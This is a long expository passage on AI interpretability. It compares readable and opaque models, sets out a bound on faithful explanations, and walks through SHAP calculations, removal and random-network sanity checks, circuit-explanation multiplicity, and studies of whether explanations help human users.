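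Some readable models can perform much better than others on the same data. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets by their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Logistic regression came within 0.04 of XGBoost on three datasets, but on another it scored 0.476 to XGBoost's 0.942. A decision tree scored 0.844 on that dataset, though a tree that accurate may be too large to read.

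Additive models do worse when several inputs matter only in combination, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains. A newer kind of readable model lets the graph of an input's effect change with the values of other inputs. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), this typically closed about a third of the performance gap between simple additive models and XGBoost.

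The gaps are largest for linear models, the simplest of all. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods with Elo ratings, as in chess. A 400-point lead means a method should win ten comparisons for every one it loses, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). Tuned linear models scored 919 and tuned LightGBM scored 1532, so LightGBM should win about 97% of the time. On average, the best method for each dataset had 31% less error than the linear models and 8% less than LightGBM.

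Opaque models have improved since then. Tabular foundation models are large networks that developers train in advance and then apply to new tables. *TabFM* (2026) reports that one of them beat AutoGluon, a system that automatically combines many models, in 72% of head-to-head comparisons. On one leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), the best methods had 31% less error than tuned linear models and 21% less than CatBoost, another method based on many trees. Researchers who showed a few years ago that a readable model matched the best tree ensemble may therefore need to repeat the comparison.

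Readable models can also take more work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tests sixteen readable methods on 216 real datasets and finds that those designed to produce very short models take much longer to train. Rudin accepts that readable models take more effort, but thinks the extra time is worth spending to avoid a bad decision about someone's health or freedom.

She proposes that the law could ban opaque models from some high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are at the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to apply, because the accuracy gap varies so much across datasets that a company has to measure it on its own data anyway.

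Rudin's position is hardest to defend when the opaque model really is better. *Stop comparing spells* gives a hypothetical example in which a readable model predicts 75% of cardiac arrests in intensive care and an opaque one predicts 85%. The opaque model would predict 100 more of every 1,000 cardiac arrests. The article's first response is that such gaps often arise because nobody has put enough work into the readable model. That may be true, but it does not help a hospital that has already done that work. If the extra warnings come in time and the false alarms are no worse, the hospital has a strong reason to use the opaque model.

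### Where simple models run out

A points score needs inputs that mean something by themselves, such as age or previous arrests. A single pixel or letter means almost nothing. Deep networks are far better than simpler models at recognising images and processing language, and some tasks, such as conversation, can't be done with a short list of rules.

For images, Rudin proposes building a network that compares parts of a picture with examples it has learned. It might identify a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in its training images. These comparisons are part of the network's calculation, not an explanation added afterward. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they are based on. Even so, a person reading the comparisons may not know which aspect of a throat made it count as similar.

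In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) calls this approach moderate interpretability by design and distinguishes it from the strong kind, which uses only simple models such as regressions and small trees. He thinks a simple model is unlikely to be an equal substitute for a deep network that performs extremely well at a clinical task.

Grote also doubts that simple kinds of model are always readable. A decision tree with enough branches is as hard to grasp as many opaque models. Caruana and colleagues faced this problem with their readmission model, which had more than 4,000 terms. They could show doctors the main terms for one patient, but did not try to examine the whole model.

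Reading a small tree can be misleading too. Suppose the lender that refused Ana uses a tree that first asks for the applicant's district and then applies a debt limit of €3,000 in Ana's district or €4,500 in the richer one. An applicant from Ana's district who owes €6,000 might conclude that the district counted against him, although the tree would have refused him in either place. *No silver bullet* argues more generally that the explanations people read off trees and rule lists can contain any number of irrelevant conditions. Even a readable model may therefore need an added explanation, although a program can quickly remove the irrelevant conditions.

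The mammography model that Grote examines shows how much remains unknown about the moderate approach. The model compares the edges of a lump with examples that radiologists marked. Its AUC was about 0.84, while the radiologists' was 0.91. The study did not make clear how an unrestricted network would have done on the same images, so any loss of accuracy from making the model readable is unknown. Grote also questions whether building a map of important regions into a network's last layers differs sharply from adding one afterwards.

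For medicine, he still prefers models that are interpretable by design. A model that does very well on a benchmark can fail badly at another hospital, so he would rather have one whose workings doctors understand reasonably well. But he accepts that this preference is a value judgement, and that new opaque models could disprove the claim that readable models are just as accurate.

### A limit on faithful explanations

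If no readable model can do the work of a language model, perhaps somebody could still explain the language model completely. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that for sufficiently complex tasks, a model cannot both perform well and have a short explanation that is completely faithful. For a question *x* with right answer *y*, they show that

−log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) + *L*|*e*| + 2 log₂(*L*|*e*| + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*

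- ***Q*(*y*|*x*)** is the probability that the model gives the right answer. The first term is the log perplexity, which is 0 bits if the probability is 1 and 10 bits if it is 1/1,024. A better model has a lower value.
- **|*e*|** is the length of the explanation in characters, and *L* is the number of bits per character, which is 7 for plain English text. The explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's probability for every possible answer to *x*, to any precision.
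- ***C*(*y*|*x*)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of the answer, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. It is small for "01" repeated a million times and large for a million random digits.
- ***c*** is a constant that does not depend on the model, the question or the answer.

Averaging over all the questions the model receives gives the same inequality for the expected values.

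The proof turns the explanation into a program. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and use them to encode the right answer, *y*, in about −log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) bits. The explanation and the encoded answer together are enough to reproduce *y*, so they cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The remaining logarithm accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

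Suppose an answer has a complexity of 3,000 bits and the model's log perplexity is 2,000 bits. Ignoring *c*, the explanation must supply about 1,000 bits, or roughly 140 characters.

The bound cannot become much stronger for answers of ordinary length. A program can always produce an answer by containing a copy of it, so an answer's complexity is at most slightly more than its length. A 300-word answer has about 1,700 characters, or 12,000 bits. Even if it were incompressible and the model gave it with certainty, the inequality would require an explanation only about as long as the answer, which most people could read in little more than a minute.

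The constant weakens the bound further. In the proof, *c* is negative and includes three times the length of the program that interprets the explanation. If that program is 10 kilobytes long, *c* is at most −240,000 bits, and the inequality imposes no constraint for a 300-word answer. A different reference computer could bring *c* closer to zero, but the theorem is about answers far more complex than those in normal conversation.

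The bound also depends on where the complexity comes from. If a question has 1,024 equally good answers, even an ideal model has a log perplexity of 10 bits. Choosing between the answers also adds about 10 bits to the complexity, so it does not make the explanation longer. Suzuki and Wang show that the bound can still be large, using a hypothetical question whose only right answer is a long, patternless string. A model that always gives this answer must have stored the string somehow, and a faithful explanation has to contain it.

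An explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the explanation for any single question. This bound may be far too low, because the theorem does not add up what the model knows across different questions. Suzuki and Wang note that the weights themselves are a completely faithful explanation, but a small model with seven billion 8-bit weights has 56 billion bits. Someone reading 238 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 4 billion bits a year and need 14 years to finish. There may be no faithful explanation short enough to read, but the inequality does not prove this for an ordinary chatbot.

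The complexity of the right answer doesn't rule out Rudin's readable models for tabular data. The right answer to "Will this person repay?" is yes or no, so a five-line score can be completely faithful.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations of large models will always be incomplete, and that researchers should explain the parts that matter for a particular use. They leave open how faithful a short, partial explanation can be. Other researchers have proved limits for feature attributions, but under either result a short statement about a huge model can still be true. For example, a regulator who asks whether a lender's model uses the applicant's district needs only a yes or no, and evidence that the answer is right.

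## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

A short statement about a large model can be true, but reading it isn't enough to tell. Some methods produce convincing explanations even of networks that have learned nothing, so researchers have to check an explanation against the model. They mostly do this by removing what the explanation names, applying the same method to a random network, or finding out whether a second analyst would reach the same explanation. Feature attributions are a good place to start, because anyone can compute a small one by hand.

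### Computing a feature attribution

SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, relies on a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's income and debt to give her a risk score of 50. To work out each input's share of the score, an analyst also needs the scores the model would give without one or both inputs. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills in values from a comparison group of other people and averages the resulting scores. Say the score is 0 with neither input, 10 with income alone and 20 with debt alone.

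If the analyst adds income first, income raises the score by 10 and debt then raises it by 40. In the other order, debt adds 20 and income adds 30. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders, which is (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 for income and (40 + 20) / 2 = 30 for debt.

With *n* inputs, the share of input *j* is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S with *j*) − *v*(S) ]

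Here S runs over every group of the other inputs, and *v*(S) is the score when the model has only the inputs in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *j*. Ten inputs have 1,024 possible groups, and a photograph's pixels have far too many to try, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

The two shares add up to 50, the gap between this applicant's score and the comparison group's average of 0. Shapley values always add up like this, so the correct total is no evidence that they are faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods built to meet this requirement do so trivially. The shares also depend on the comparison group. If the lender compared the applicant only with other people it had refused, whose average score was 45, her shares would add up to 5.

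The shares are a poor guide to what the model would do if something changed. Compare the model above with one that simply adds 20 points for this income and 30 for this debt:

| Inputs the model has | Score, first model | Score, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 10 | 20 |
| Debt only | 20 | 30 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |

Both models have Shapley shares of 20 for income and 30 for debt. But removing the debt figure lowers the first model's score by 40 and the second's by 30. This is because 20 of the first model's points appear only when this income and this debt occur together, and Shapley's rule splits those points equally between the two inputs. An analyst could show the difference by reporting 10 for income, 20 for debt and 20 for the combination. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) similarly assigns shares to groups of inputs. It proves that shares for single inputs fail even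 on some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs.

### Removing what the explanation names

If an attribution ranks debt first, removing debt should change the output more than removing any other input. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when researchers remove the top-ranked inputs, and sufficiency is the drop when they keep only those inputs. For the first model above, with debt ranked first, these are 40 and 30. For images, researchers often use deletion, in which they remove pixels gradually, from most to least important, and record how fast the output falls. In insertion, they start from a blank image and add the most important pixels first.

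*GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies deletion to a neural network that models the Earth system, with Hurricane Laura as one of its cases. The researchers removed the top-ranked inputs by setting them to zero on a standardised scale, and concluded that the attributions did well at capturing what drove the predictions. They always kept the predicted quantity's value at the same place six hours earlier. The network copies this value straight to its output, so if they had removed it, any ranking that put it first would have looked faithful.

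The main difficulty is that an analyst has to put something in place of what she removes. Suppose a model computes 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, and *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 10. Replacing *x*₁ with zero lowers the output by 3, and replacing *x*₂ with zero lowers it by 10, so *x*₂ looks more important. But if the analyst adds 0.5 to each input separately, the output rises by 1.5 for *x*₁ and 0.5 for *x*₂, so *x*₁ looks more important. Both results are correct, but the first test measures how much each input adds to the output compared with zero, while the second measures how sensitive the output is to a change in each input.

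In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that, for linear models, replacing inputs with zero favours one set of attribution methods and adding noise favours another. They also compared more than 15 methods on a standard image classifier, replacing pixels with noise, a single colour, shuffled pixels and other substitutes. The ranking of the methods under deletion depended heavily on the substitute, so a researcher could make a favourite method look best by choosing a suitable substitute.

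Removal also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. If a black square covers a dog's head and the classifier's confidence falls, the head may have mattered, or the training data may have contained no dogs with black squares. Picard and colleagues found that no existing substitute both removed the information and left a realistic image, even when another model filled the gap with a plausible picture. When they replaced whole images with the substitutes, the classifier still confidently assigned a class in most cases. Insertion gave more stable rankings than deletion, but 80% of the insertion score came from highly unrealistic images. They designed a new substitute for each model, which improved the trade-off between removing information and keeping the image realistic.

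A removal score can be good even after the mechanism it is supposed to reveal has been disabled. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimized attribution maps for insertion scores, and the scores stayed high after it disabled the internal features that supported the original prediction. It could also get confident predictions from completely black images.

One proposed remedy is to retrain the model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in which researchers delete the top-ranked pixels from every image, train a new network on what is left and measure its accuracy. The new network has been trained on images with gaps, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), the popular methods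 DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did badly on this test. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels they ranked highest had been deleted.

But the retrained network may learn to use pixels that the original ignored, so the test measures which pixels contain information about the answer more than which ones the original model used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that an attribution with less information about the model can get a better ROAR score, and finds that simple processing, which need not involve the model, often improves the score by blurring the map. The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the answer. If an attribution outlines a dog and the researchers delete everything inside the outline, a dog-shaped hole remains. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026)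 cites this problem and avoids retraining by generating a new version of the video without the content being tested. As a check, it also deletes the same number of items at random.

Removing inputs one at a time can miss an input that the model uses. Suppose a lender's model rejects anyone who has a large debt or a recent missed payment, and an applicant has both. Removing either fact alone doesn't change the decision, so neither appears to matter. The analyst has to remove both together to see the effect, and with many inputs there are too many combinations to try.

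DeGrave and colleagues avoided several of these problems in their marker swaps, because they kept the edited X-rays fairly realistic and also swapped random patches for comparison. Such a comparison makes a removal test much more convincing, because almost any damage to an image changes the output somewhat.

### Comparing a trained network with a random one

A network with random weights has learned nothing from data. If an explanation method produces much the same picture for it as for a trained network, the picture cannot show what the trained network learned.

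Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) on several methods for highlighting the important parts of an image. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shirt might have the label "shoe". They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

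Two methods passed: the plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes with a small change in each pixel, and Grad-CAM, which works from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation failed. It is like the gradient but discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. People found them persuasive because an outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the answer "bird".

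Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, had a mixed result. After the researchers randomised many layers, the signs of the map's values, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched the original map. But the bird was still visible, so someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed the change.

The test is good at exposing a useless method, but passing it is weak evidence that a method works. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated it on images made to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, highlighting the right object and producing maps that clearly differed from those for a random network. The paper concludes that the test may be too weak to show which of the existing methods is better.

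*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the criticism from saliency maps to most of the field. Its title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scan measures many places, and if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 of them will produce about 50. The researchers had deliberately left out the usual correction for these false alarms.

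The paper reports a similar result with BERT, a language model. The researchers gave it random weights, showed it 300 film reviews and found parts of its activity that correlated with whether a review was favourable. The usual correction would remove these correlations, but it would not solve a harder problem with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a review is favourable, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, they often conclude that the network has learned to represent that property.

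To test such a conclusion, the paper proposes running the same analysis on *B* random versions of the network and calculating

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If three of 100 random networks matched the trained one, *p* would be 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, since the smallest possible *p* is then 1/21. The test therefore takes fairly little compute and doesn't require training another large model.

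On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the model. On identifying nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random versions. The researchers also tested a well-known finding that language models represent where places are on a map. In Pythia-160m, a small model, the numbers that stand for the place names before any further processing already contained much of this information. Probes on the final layers still did significantly better than probes on random ones, which is some evidence of learning.

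The probe correctly shows that BERT's activations contain information about film reviews. A word such as "excellent" is good evidence of a favourable review, and a random network preserves enough of the original words for a probe to detect that evidence. The probe's success therefore does not show that the network computed the information or uses it to produce its answers.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with sparse autoencoders. Researchers often judge these by having a language model describe the text that activates each part, then checking whether the description can be used to pick out that text. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In many settings,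 the trained and random models scored similarly. The gap was clearer in the smallest models, and in the largest the scores overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each word's numbers with fresh noise every time it appeared.

A part that responds to the word "cat" is easy to describe, and a random network can contain one because the word is already distinct when it enters the network. But when Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each part, they found that parts in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. Parts in the random models stayed close to single words. The study shows that a high average score for readable descriptions is weak evidence without a random network's score for comparison. It doesn't show that sparse autoencoders fail to find what a model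 has learned, and whether they are useful in practice is a separate question.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates. This means stating exactly which question an explanation answers, reporting how uncertain it is, comparing it with explanations of suitable random systems, and checking whether the evidence supports only one explanation. One objection is that the failures are specific to particular methods and better methods will fix them. The paper replies that many of the fixes so far have been statistical ones, added case by case. It exempts exploratory work, where the aim is to come up with ideas rather than test them. That seems reasonable as long as nobody presents the ideas to a regulator as findings.

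### What an attribution cannot tell anyone

A method can pass the random-network test and still mislead people about what would happen if an input changed. Suppose the lender's risk score depends only on debt, and the applicant owes €5,000. Half the comparison group owe €1,000 and half owe €9,000. Here are two possible models:

| Debt | €1,000 | €4,900 | €5,000 | €5,100 | €9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
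| Score, rising model | 10 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 50 |
| Score, falling model | 10 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 50 |

The comparison group's average score is 30 under both models, so the attribution to debt is 50 − 30 = 20 in each. But if the applicant repays €100, her risk score falls under the first model and rises under the second. The attribution is the same because it depends only on her score and the comparison group's average, so it contains no information about how her score changes just above or below €5,000.

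*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this with a theorem that covers every complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the inputs' shares add up to the difference between the model's output and the comparison average. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's share depends only on its own function.

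Suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the score rises or falls with debt near this applicant. Her specificity is her chance of being right when the score rises, taking the worst case over all the rising models. Her sensitivity is the same for the falling ones. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" gives 1 + 0, so both total 1. No way of reading the attribution guarantees a higher total. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model is sensitive to an input at all. A positive share doesn't imply that increasing the input would increase the output, and a share of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the input.

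The proof works the same way as the table. For any behaviour near the applicant and any share, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both, by changing what the model does further away until the average gives the chosen share. This requires a class of models flexible enough to bend in a few places, as ordinary neural networks are, and a comparison group that lies partly outside the range the user cares about. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where attributions reveal the direction of an effect.

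The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead people about the networks developers actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. Judgments based on SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images.

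People draw such conclusions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. That may have been true of those trials, but the Shapley values alone could not establish it.

The remedy is to test the model directly. An analyst who wants to know what repaying €100 of a €5,000 debt would do can enter a debt of €4,900 and read the new score. This takes one run of the model and gives the kind of answer that the European Court suggested for credit decisions. Testing is harder when a question covers many inputs at once. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels where a hospital's watermark might appear, and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly. Detecting with over 90% probability whether the watermark matters takes about 20,000 runs. By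 the same formula, a single pixel would take five. For many models 20,000 runs are practical, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Circuits seem to offer firmer evidence than attributions because they are found by intervening inside the network. Researchers replace the activation of one part with its value from a different input and see whether the output changes. They discard the parts that make little difference, then check whether the remaining circuit can reproduce the behaviour alone. This is a removal test on the network's parts, so it can miss a mechanism that has a duplicate, just as it can miss either of the lender's two reasons for refusal.

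*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network has one input, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Removing either part leaves a circuit that still gives the correct output for both inputs. An analyst could report either circuit as the explanation, and a rule to prefer the smallest would not help, since they are the same size. The analyst can settle the question by setting B to 1 while the input is 0. The network's output becomes 1, which the circuit containing only A cannot explain. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish the candidate explanations.

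Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of tiny trained networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

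The researchers tried every circuit in this network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate procedures and searching for places in the network that behaved as those procedures predicted when they intervened on them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

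The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. These networks are far smaller than any language model, and nobody can count every circuit in a large network. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

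They also consider whether this matters. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If a developer only wants to predict or change a network's behaviour, any circuit that allows this may be good enough. It matters much more when someone claims to have found how the network works, or when two companies could examine the same network and give a regulator incompatible explanations.

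### Whether a second analyst would agree

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measures how often this would happen. Mahale imagines two competent analysts who examine the same model with the same software but choose different settings, all of which other researchers have used. They then write a statement for the technical documentation that Annex IV of the EU's AI Act requires.

The model was GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices, including how to search for the circuit, what to replace the removed parts with, how to score the result and how large a circuit to accept. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about whether the behaviour lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers and how widely it was spread.

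Mahale preregistered 18,480 combinations of settings. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 8,279 yielded no circuit that met the requirements, and the other 7,561 each produced a claim. Two combinations chosen at random from those 7,561 gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, at 41.1%, was that the behaviour was spread widely with its centre in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that it was in a few parts of the late layers.

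The disagreement rate is

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

where *N* is the number of analyses and the sum runs over the different claims, each made *n* times. It is the chance that two different analyses, picked at random, give different claims. Suppose ten analysts examine a model, and six reach one claim, three reach another and one reaches a third. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of analysts. The pairs that agree number 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36, so the disagreement rate is 1 − 36/90 = 0.6.

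Mahale proposes that a company should be able to file a claim only if the most common answer has a large enough share of all the analyses. The study considers requirements of 80%, 90% and 95%. The ten analysts' most common answer has a 60% share, so it fails even the 80% requirement, as did GPT-2's, at 41.1%. Simpler claims failed too. The vaguest statement meant for the public had only two possible versions, and the more common one had a 72.9% share.

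An 80% requirement is not very strict. If eight of ten analysts agreed and the other two shared a different view, the claim would pass, but two analysts picked at random would disagree 36% of the time. The company would also write the list of defensible settings itself. It would have to cite a source for each, but it could leave out settings that gave unfavorable answers, so a regulator would need to check the list or write it.

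Agreeing on one setting would help less than one might hope:

| What Mahale held fixed | Chance that two settings disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The method of scoring circuits | 59.4% |
| The circuit's size, with size left out of the claim | 27.1% |

The scoring method made more difference than any other single choice. The random seed, which determined the example sentences, made almost none.

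Mahale also compared the circuits with random ones. Among circuits of equal size, the real ones disagreed 27.5% of the time and the random ones 42.3%. The search methods were therefore finding something about the network, though not reliably enough to pass the filing test. When the comparison did not control for size, the random circuits seemed more consistent, with a disagreement rate of 67.7%. This was misleading, because a large random circuit touches every part of the network and so always produces the same claim.

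Some of the disagreement probably comes from circuits that a careful analyst would have rejected. About a third of the 7,561 circuits had only ten of the network's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits completed about half the sentences correctly, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. All the circuits with 5,000 connections or more led to the same claim. But the ten-connection circuits came from published settings, so an analyst could have defended them.

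The larger limitation is that the study covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on Pythia-160m but had not done so when the paper appeared in August 2026. The 73.2% figure therefore can't be applied to today's large models, where disagreement might be higher or lower.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), from two months earlier, suggests a more optimistic reading. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text, and they varied only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but a circuit found with rare words generally worked on common ones too. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.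 The researchers concluded that the circuits were different samples of one mechanism. To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to use two separate rules, and the method detected the difference.

If the same were true of Mahale's circuits, the conflicting claims would matter less. Mahale compared which sentences each circuit completed correctly. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of the sentences, which is almost exactly what chance would produce for circuits of that accuracy, so these circuits do not seem to be interchangeable. Both studies can be right, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the search method, while Mahale changed the method.

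Bayat Makou and colleagues also found a reason to distrust some high scores for circuits. Many researchers select particular connections for a circuit but then test it with every outgoing connection of its parts. This raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. It is therefore hard to judge a claim that a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour without knowing which connections the researchers kept in the test.

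Researchers have begun to look for circuits that survive such changes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that a circuit can change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define the behaviour, and proposes a method that guarantees a stable result for limited changes to the examples. *CIRCUS* (2026) runs the search with many settings and records how often each connection appears. An analyst can then report as the core those connections that nearly always appear, and treat those that depend on the settings as uncertain. So far its experiments cover short factual prompts and models with one to two billion weights.

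An explanation can be repeatable without being true of the model. Two analysts who applied guided backpropagation to the same photograph would get the same outlines, but they would get nearly the same outlines from a network with random weights.

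## Testing whether an explanation helps the people who use it

An explanation can be true of a model and still not help anyone. Researchers at the University of Michigan trained a model to predict pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older, and showed clinicians heatmaps of what it relied on in each chest X-ray. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To recognize the bias from a heatmap, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, remember that low bone density is a sign of age, and conclude that the model was predicting pneumonia from age. The heatmaps made little difference to the clinicians' accuracy.

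*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats faithfulness and understandability as separate properties. Researchers can check faithfulness by experimenting on the model, but they need human participants to check understandability.

### Three groups and some wrong answers

The basic experiment compares people working alone, people who see the model's output, and people who see both the output and an explanation. The difference in performance between the last two groups measures what the explanation adds. Researchers have to include some wrong outputs and report those cases separately, because overall accuracy can hide the harm an explanation does.

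Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with a model's advice, and the explanation merely makes the advice more persuasive:

| What people see | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Score if the model is right 80 times | Score if it is right 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 80% | 50% | 74 | 65 |
| Output and explanation | 90% | 70% | 78 | 60 |

The explanation makes people worse at catching errors, but with the better model it still raises their score. They would have scored 80 by accepting every model output.

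*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies with this problem. Explanations improved people's performance in all eight, but the model would have done better alone. In one study, participants trying to spot fake reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, while the model was right 87% of the time. Such studies can't show whether the explanations helped people judge the model's advice or just persuaded them to take it.

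Researchers can also change the explanation while keeping the advice the same. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the developers of an insulin-dosing system shuffled the reasons attached to its recommendations in ten cases without telling the doctors. If doctors decide just as well with shuffled reasons, the content of the real reasons is not helping them.

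### A readable model that hid its mistakes

A readable model should pass this kind of test easily, since people can see exactly how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predicted price. For nearly all the apartments, everyone was given the same prediction.

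People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than others followed the hidden eight-fact model, even though copying its predictions would have made them more accurate.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000, which was far too much. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels, had the same result.

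This probably happened because the weights distracted people from the apartment. When participants estimated every price before they saw the model, the difference disappeared. It also disappeared when a message warned them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw this warning corrected the model more, whether or not they could see the weights, even though the warning explained nothing about the model. This supports giving a loan officer a notice about unusual applicants, as in Ana's case, before giving her the model's formula.

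The researchers read the model's weights to work out which apartment it would get wrong, so readability helped them find a fault even though it hindered the participants using the predictions. The participants were also members of the public, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms anyway. The experiment is therefore not a case against readable models in general.

### Highlighted words and heatmaps

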